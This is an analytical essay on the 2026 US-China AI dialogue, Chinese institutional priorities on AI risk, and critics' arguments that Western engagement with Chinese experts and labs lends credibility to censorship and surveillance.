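In May 2026, after Donald Trump's visit to China, the two governments agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the end of a two-year freeze. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

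The White House called the talks agreed during the visit a "Super Intelligence" dialogue. The term is Trump's preferred name for AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains, and does not refer specifically to machines far more capable than people. The Chinese text just uses "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. There Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in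 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

The meeting did produce one agreement on AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans to always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether either military will have to change anything. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round.

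Chinese experts had asked for much of this in advance. In January 2026 Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. On 12 May, just before Trump's visit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI safety and a channel for the governments to communicate about incidents. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted both sides to focus on narrow issues where their interests overlap. By November the governments had agreed on the incident channel, and Bessent was talking about exchanges on testing.

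The close match doesn't prove that the experts caused the agreement. Hotlines are a standard tool between rival powers, and Washington had its own reasons to want one. Pressure from abroad also seems to have mattered in the earlier talks. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant from the Biden administration recalls that China first gave American proposals for talks a "cold shoulder", partly because of export controls. Beijing changed its mind after it realised that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. Experts like Xiao had practical proposals ready, so they may have mattered most once the leaders had decided to talk.

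### What competes with catastrophic risk

The strongest evidence against experts having wide influence on policy is the balance of power inside the Chinese government. Lee argues that the main debate in China is between control and speed, while in the US it is between safety and speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC mostly favor control. The state planning commission and the industry ministry push for speed under the "AI+" initiative, which aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The people who work on frontier risks, including those at Shanghai AI Lab, appear to have far less authority than either group.

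In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that named six categories of AI risk. He began with political security and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and tighter governance of online information, but not slower development. The essay is consistent with the state-affiliated think tank's ranking of loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Xi's speech and the CAC's framework suggest that loss of control has since become a higher priority, though it still competes with concerns backed by much stronger institutions.

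China's reaction to proposals for a slowdown also weakens Concordia's case, but less than it first appears to. Amodei also wanted Washington to withhold chips from China, so Beijing had reason to dismiss his plan as "fearmongering" whatever it thought of the risks. Trump was no more supportive, calling efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China.

Lee thinks Chinese companies are less concerned about a future capability threshold than about breaking existing rules, especially on politically sensitive content, because a violation can endanger the business. Elmgren, Singer and Guest found in AI Frontiers that no Chinese company had fulfilled its Seoul commitments, but few had made them. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories, though others later joined a domestic pledge through the AI Industry Alliance. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models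 for frontier risks without publishing the results.

There are some signs of change. In September and October 2026, Concordia's newsletter reported that Zhipu had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot was limiting Kimi's help with cyberattacks. The companies may have been following experts' advice, responding to pressure from regulators, or protecting their reputations abroad.

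## The critics' case that engagement lends credibility to censorship and surveillance

Published criticism that names Concordia is hard to find. Most critics address the wider belief that Chinese and Western ideas of safety are converging, or object to other events and institutions. The closest thing to a direct attack is in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler writes that some people in the AI safety community want to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks, and calls them "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power. Concordia also favors such cooperation, but Remler doesn't name it in that passage. His chart comparing Chinese and American models on hacking tasks draws partly on Concordia's test scores.

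### What Chinese standards test for

Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, argued in July 2025 that the word "safety" hides a basic difference. He was responding to Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Singer had cited a safety pledge signed by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers on the need for safeguards.

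Colville noted that ten of the 17 companies had also contributed to a series of AI safety standards that the CAC released in March 2025, to take effect in November. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks". Some match international practice, but breaches of "core socialist values" come first, including "undermining national unity and social stability". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The pledge included "red-teaming", or trying to provoke unsafe answers from a model, but under the standards much of that work consists of checking for political errors.

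A set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standards, suggests how broad the political categories are. The questions test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as something that can threaten state power, and academic research or public art as something that can be a form of "terrorism and extremism". The publishers marketed the set as a supplement to the standards, so companies may be free to write milder questions.

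Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and gave stock statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes but also promoted the government's efforts. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that any such process existed. Colville reports only these two questions, doesn't say how often he repeated them, and gives no answers from Western models for comparison. His examples illustrate the rules well but can't establish how common such answers are.

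Larger tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Remler summarises, support him. CAISI asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Chinese and English, and measured how far the answers reflected party talking points. It ran the models on its own machines, so filters in the companies' apps could not affect the results. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.3% and a version released four months later scored 25.7%. In English, the score rose from 0.9% to 15.9%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 25% and an Alibaba model about 14%.

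Remler concludes that Chinese models become more ideological with each generation. His figures show this for DeepSeek, but he gives only one model each for Moonshot and Alibaba, which is not enough to show a trend across the industry.

A government can censor models and still worry about catastrophe, which is the best reply to Colville and Remler. Remler writes that Chinese AI governance is "not about safety in the Western sense", and cites a 2025 framework that lists "challenges to existing social order" among its risks. The framework also covers loss of control. According to AI Frontiers, Clark noted that Shanghai AI Lab's tests have moved closer to American and British ones in both risks and methods. The lab used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute. Colville himself says scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

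His evidence is therefore a stronger objection to claims of convergence than to dialogue. China requires the political tests, but most testing for catastrophic risks there remains voluntary.

It is harder to answer Colville's further point that some Western lists of catastrophic risks include authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion. On that view, censorship is one of the dangers that safety work should prevent, and the Chinese state is a source of it. Talks about biological weapons or runaway systems could still be worthwhile, but if organisers always leave information control off the agenda, they let the Chinese side narrow what counts as a catastrophic risk.

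### The attacks on Bernie Sanders's event

Other critics object to the meetings themselves. They argue that an invitation makes Chinese officials and their advisers look respectable and gives them influence over Western policy. The clearest recent example is a discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. It was not a Concordia event. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined online. The other panellists were Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal.

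US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's worries about AI, but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" just after Beijing blocked Meta's purchase of the AI start-up Manus.

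The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the fullest case that the event served Beijing. It points out that Xue is a counsellor to China's State Council and chairs a government expert committee on AI governance, and that he and Zeng often appear in English-language state media. Zeng, for instance, wrote a 2022 China Daily article that echoed one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. The institute also notes that a month before the panel, Sanders had introduced a bill to halt construction of American data centres, and it calls the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign".

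The affiliations are real, and an audience ought to know about them. The evidence for a campaign behind the panel is much weaker. Xue criticised American chip controls on Chinese television in February 2025, 14 months before the event. The institute puts the interview less than three months before the event and says that he repeated the argument at the Capitol. His remarks do not mention chip controls in the transcript published in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. He said the idea of a race between the two countries was inaccurate and called for "safe zones" where they could work together. Zeng said that nobody yet had scientific evidence of how to keep superintelligence safe, a warning that applies to Chinese developers as much as to American ones.

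Some of the critics also have interests of their own, though this doesn't make them wrong. The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* includes the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, among the critics of China's role. Influence campaigns are also not unique to China. A non-profit with links to executives at OpenAI and Palantir has paid influencers to promote AI and "stoke fears about China", according to a Wired investigation that Domino Theory cites.

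The transcript contains better evidence than the critics offer that engagement can make censorship look respectable. When Sanders asked how China regulates the risks of AI, Xue described flexible rules, laws on data and privacy, temporary measures for generative AI, and voluntary commitments by companies. He admitted "weaknesses and problems here and there", but did not mention that the measures for generative AI require models to reflect socialist values and refuse content that "subverts state power". In answer to a question about children, he spoke of new rules to ensure that online information is accurate and true. A listener who knew nothing else about China could easily have taken all this for ordinary consumer protection, and Xue could give that impression without saying anything false, by leaving out the censorship.

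The people most likely to fill such a gap usually can't take part. The Human Rights Foundation's *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) points out that China has silenced independent journalists, labour advocates and human rights lawyers who challenge harms from AI. It argues that the absence of visible opposition should not be mistaken for public consensus. Concordia faces the same problem, because the Chinese experts who can speak freely at its events and keep their jobs are people the state tolerates, however carefully Concordia chooses them. The foundation asks for "clear-eyed caution" in cooperating with China on AI, which is a more useful demand than a boycott. For example, a host could state each speaker's official positions and invite someone from the Chinese diaspora to describe how the rules work in practice.

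The charge that Concordia lends Beijing respectability applies more to its work at WAIC than at the Capitol. Tse advises the conference, and Concordia holds a forum there. In July 2026 Concordia announced Xi's attendance and invited readers to its forum in the same newsletter post. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions, so foreign guests probably have some value to the government. The guests can also gain access to officials. Concordia reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, discussed safety privately with Chinese officials at the 2025 conference. It is unclear whether those officials did anything differently afterwards.

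Sanders told his critics that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). He is right that talking to a government does not mean endorsing it. But the comparison is incomplete because everyone knows Xi represents the Chinese government, while a professor on a panel may appear to speak only as a scientist.

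Jack Butler, in a Wall Street Journal column reposted on Power Line as *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), rejects any collaboration with China on AI. He argues that the Soviet Union often broke its arms control agreements and that only American force made it comply. His argument supports verifying agreements and keeping some leverage, but it doesn't show that the United States would have been safer without the talks.

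Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, makes a more hard-headed argument for dialogue. She says Washington can learn from talks where Chinese AI is going and what its "successes and failures" are. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument should appeal to people who distrust Beijing, but Chinese participants learn about American weaknesses too, and participants who suspect their counterparts of gathering intelligence will say less. That would be a particular problem for Concordia, which needs both sides to trust it.

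### Laboratories with links to surveillance

The critics' most concrete charge is that joint research helps institutions involved in repression. In December 2025 Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm, published an investigation of Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). SAIRI is not Concordia's partner Shanghai AI Lab, despite the similar name. According to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), Zhejiang Lab and SAIRI have written about 3,000 papers with foreign researchers since 2020.

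Some of this work has obvious uses for the police, such as recognising people by their gait or following several people through a crowd. SAIRI's director is a senior scientist from the state company that built the predictive policing system behind mass detentions in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with China's Ministry of Public Security and with the surveillance companies SenseTime and iFlytek. Its papers acknowledge money from the US National Science Foundation 13 times, from the National Institutes of Health three times and from the Office of Naval Research once. A British public research funder gave $13 million to a University of Bath programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as a partner.

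The links between institutions are well documented, but the press release gives less evidence that particular joint papers were used in surveillance products. It says that techniques from medical imaging "can be extended" to identifying people, which is true of much computer vision research. The figure of 3,000 covers joint papers of all kinds. The investigation did find a weakness in the checks, which is that funders rarely list the Chinese laboratories as grant recipients, so nobody examines them even though they gain knowledge through the joint work. A joint paper on AI safety could escape scrutiny in the same way.

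Shanghai AI Lab is also connected to SenseTime, which the United States has sanctioned over abuses in Xinjiang. Tang Xiao'ou, SenseTime's founder, directed the lab before his death in December 2023, and SenseTime helped develop the lab's first InternLM model. A Western partner can't assume that the lab is separate from the surveillance industry just because the Strategy Risks investigation was about another organization, though these ties are not evidence that the lab's safety research has aided surveillance.

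Remler shows how general-purpose models end up in such uses. SenseTime and iFlytek have used DeepSeek-R1 and other models to improve their products. A leaked dataset from a server linked to Baidu contained instructions for models to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". CyberCX, an Australian security firm, identified a Zhipu researcher who was using AI to run thousands of social media accounts aimed at Americans. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the red lines in Beijing, and the company regularly sends people to international safety meetings. The researcher may have acted without the company's knowledge, but evidently one can't infer much about a company's other activities from a signature on a safety statement.

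Concordia's defenders can reply that shared risk tests are separate from surveillance technology, which is largely true of tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither a test of whether an agent can copy itself to another server nor a channel for reporting incidents helps a camera recognise a face. Shared tests also let outsiders compare Chinese and foreign models. Remler wants such comparisons and complains that many of the most rigorous Western evaluations leave out Chinese models.

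Remler's evidence suggests that public tests can improve safety in China. When Chinese developers moved to reasoning models, some of their safeguards collapsed. On one set of questions about harmful uses of biology, refusal rates fell from 98% to 6% for Tencent's models and from 96% to 7% for ByteDance's. Refusals recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the problem. Remler takes this as a sign that developers patch their models to match published scores. He may be right, but a model that refuses because of outside pressure is still safer than one that doesn't refuse.

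The separation is much less clear for alignment research. Remler thinks Chinese companies use alignment training, among other methods, to build the party's positions into their models. A technique that makes it harder for users to get a model to break its rules will work whether the rule forbids instructions for making a pathogen or an honest answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Chinese companies can use such a technique once it is published, so boycotting joint work would achieve little unless Western researchers also stopped publishing. But a Western laboratory that helps a Chinese partner apply the technique is more directly involved in how it is used.

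Keeping the technical work separate also doesn't stop a laboratory from using its foreign partners' reputations. It can name them on every project, including those they had nothing to do with. Western institutions can limit this by working on specific tests, publishing the results and avoiding general partnership agreements, but they can't prevent it entirely.

### How to tell whether engagement legitimises repression

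To show that engagement lends credibility to censorship and surveillance, critics would need evidence that it changes what somebody believes or does. In a survey experiment, researchers could describe China's AI rules to two groups, tell only one that Western scientists work with Chinese institutions on safety, and compare how acceptable each group finds the censorship. They could also check whether Chinese state media quote foreign guests in defence of content controls or only on catastrophic risk. The most serious evidence would be a government copying China's political rules and citing international safety meetings as its reason.

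Western institutions may also become less willing to criticise China once they work with it. The closest thing to a measurement is the Strategy Risks investigation, which found that only two of about 30 major AI ethics centres had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. Several of the silent centres belonged to universities with Chinese collaborations, but so did Stanford's institute, which spoke out. Showing that engagement caused the silence would require comparing centres with and without Chinese partners, or checking whether centres said less after their partnerships began. The press release reports neither comparison, and neither Colville nor Remler tries to measure the effect.
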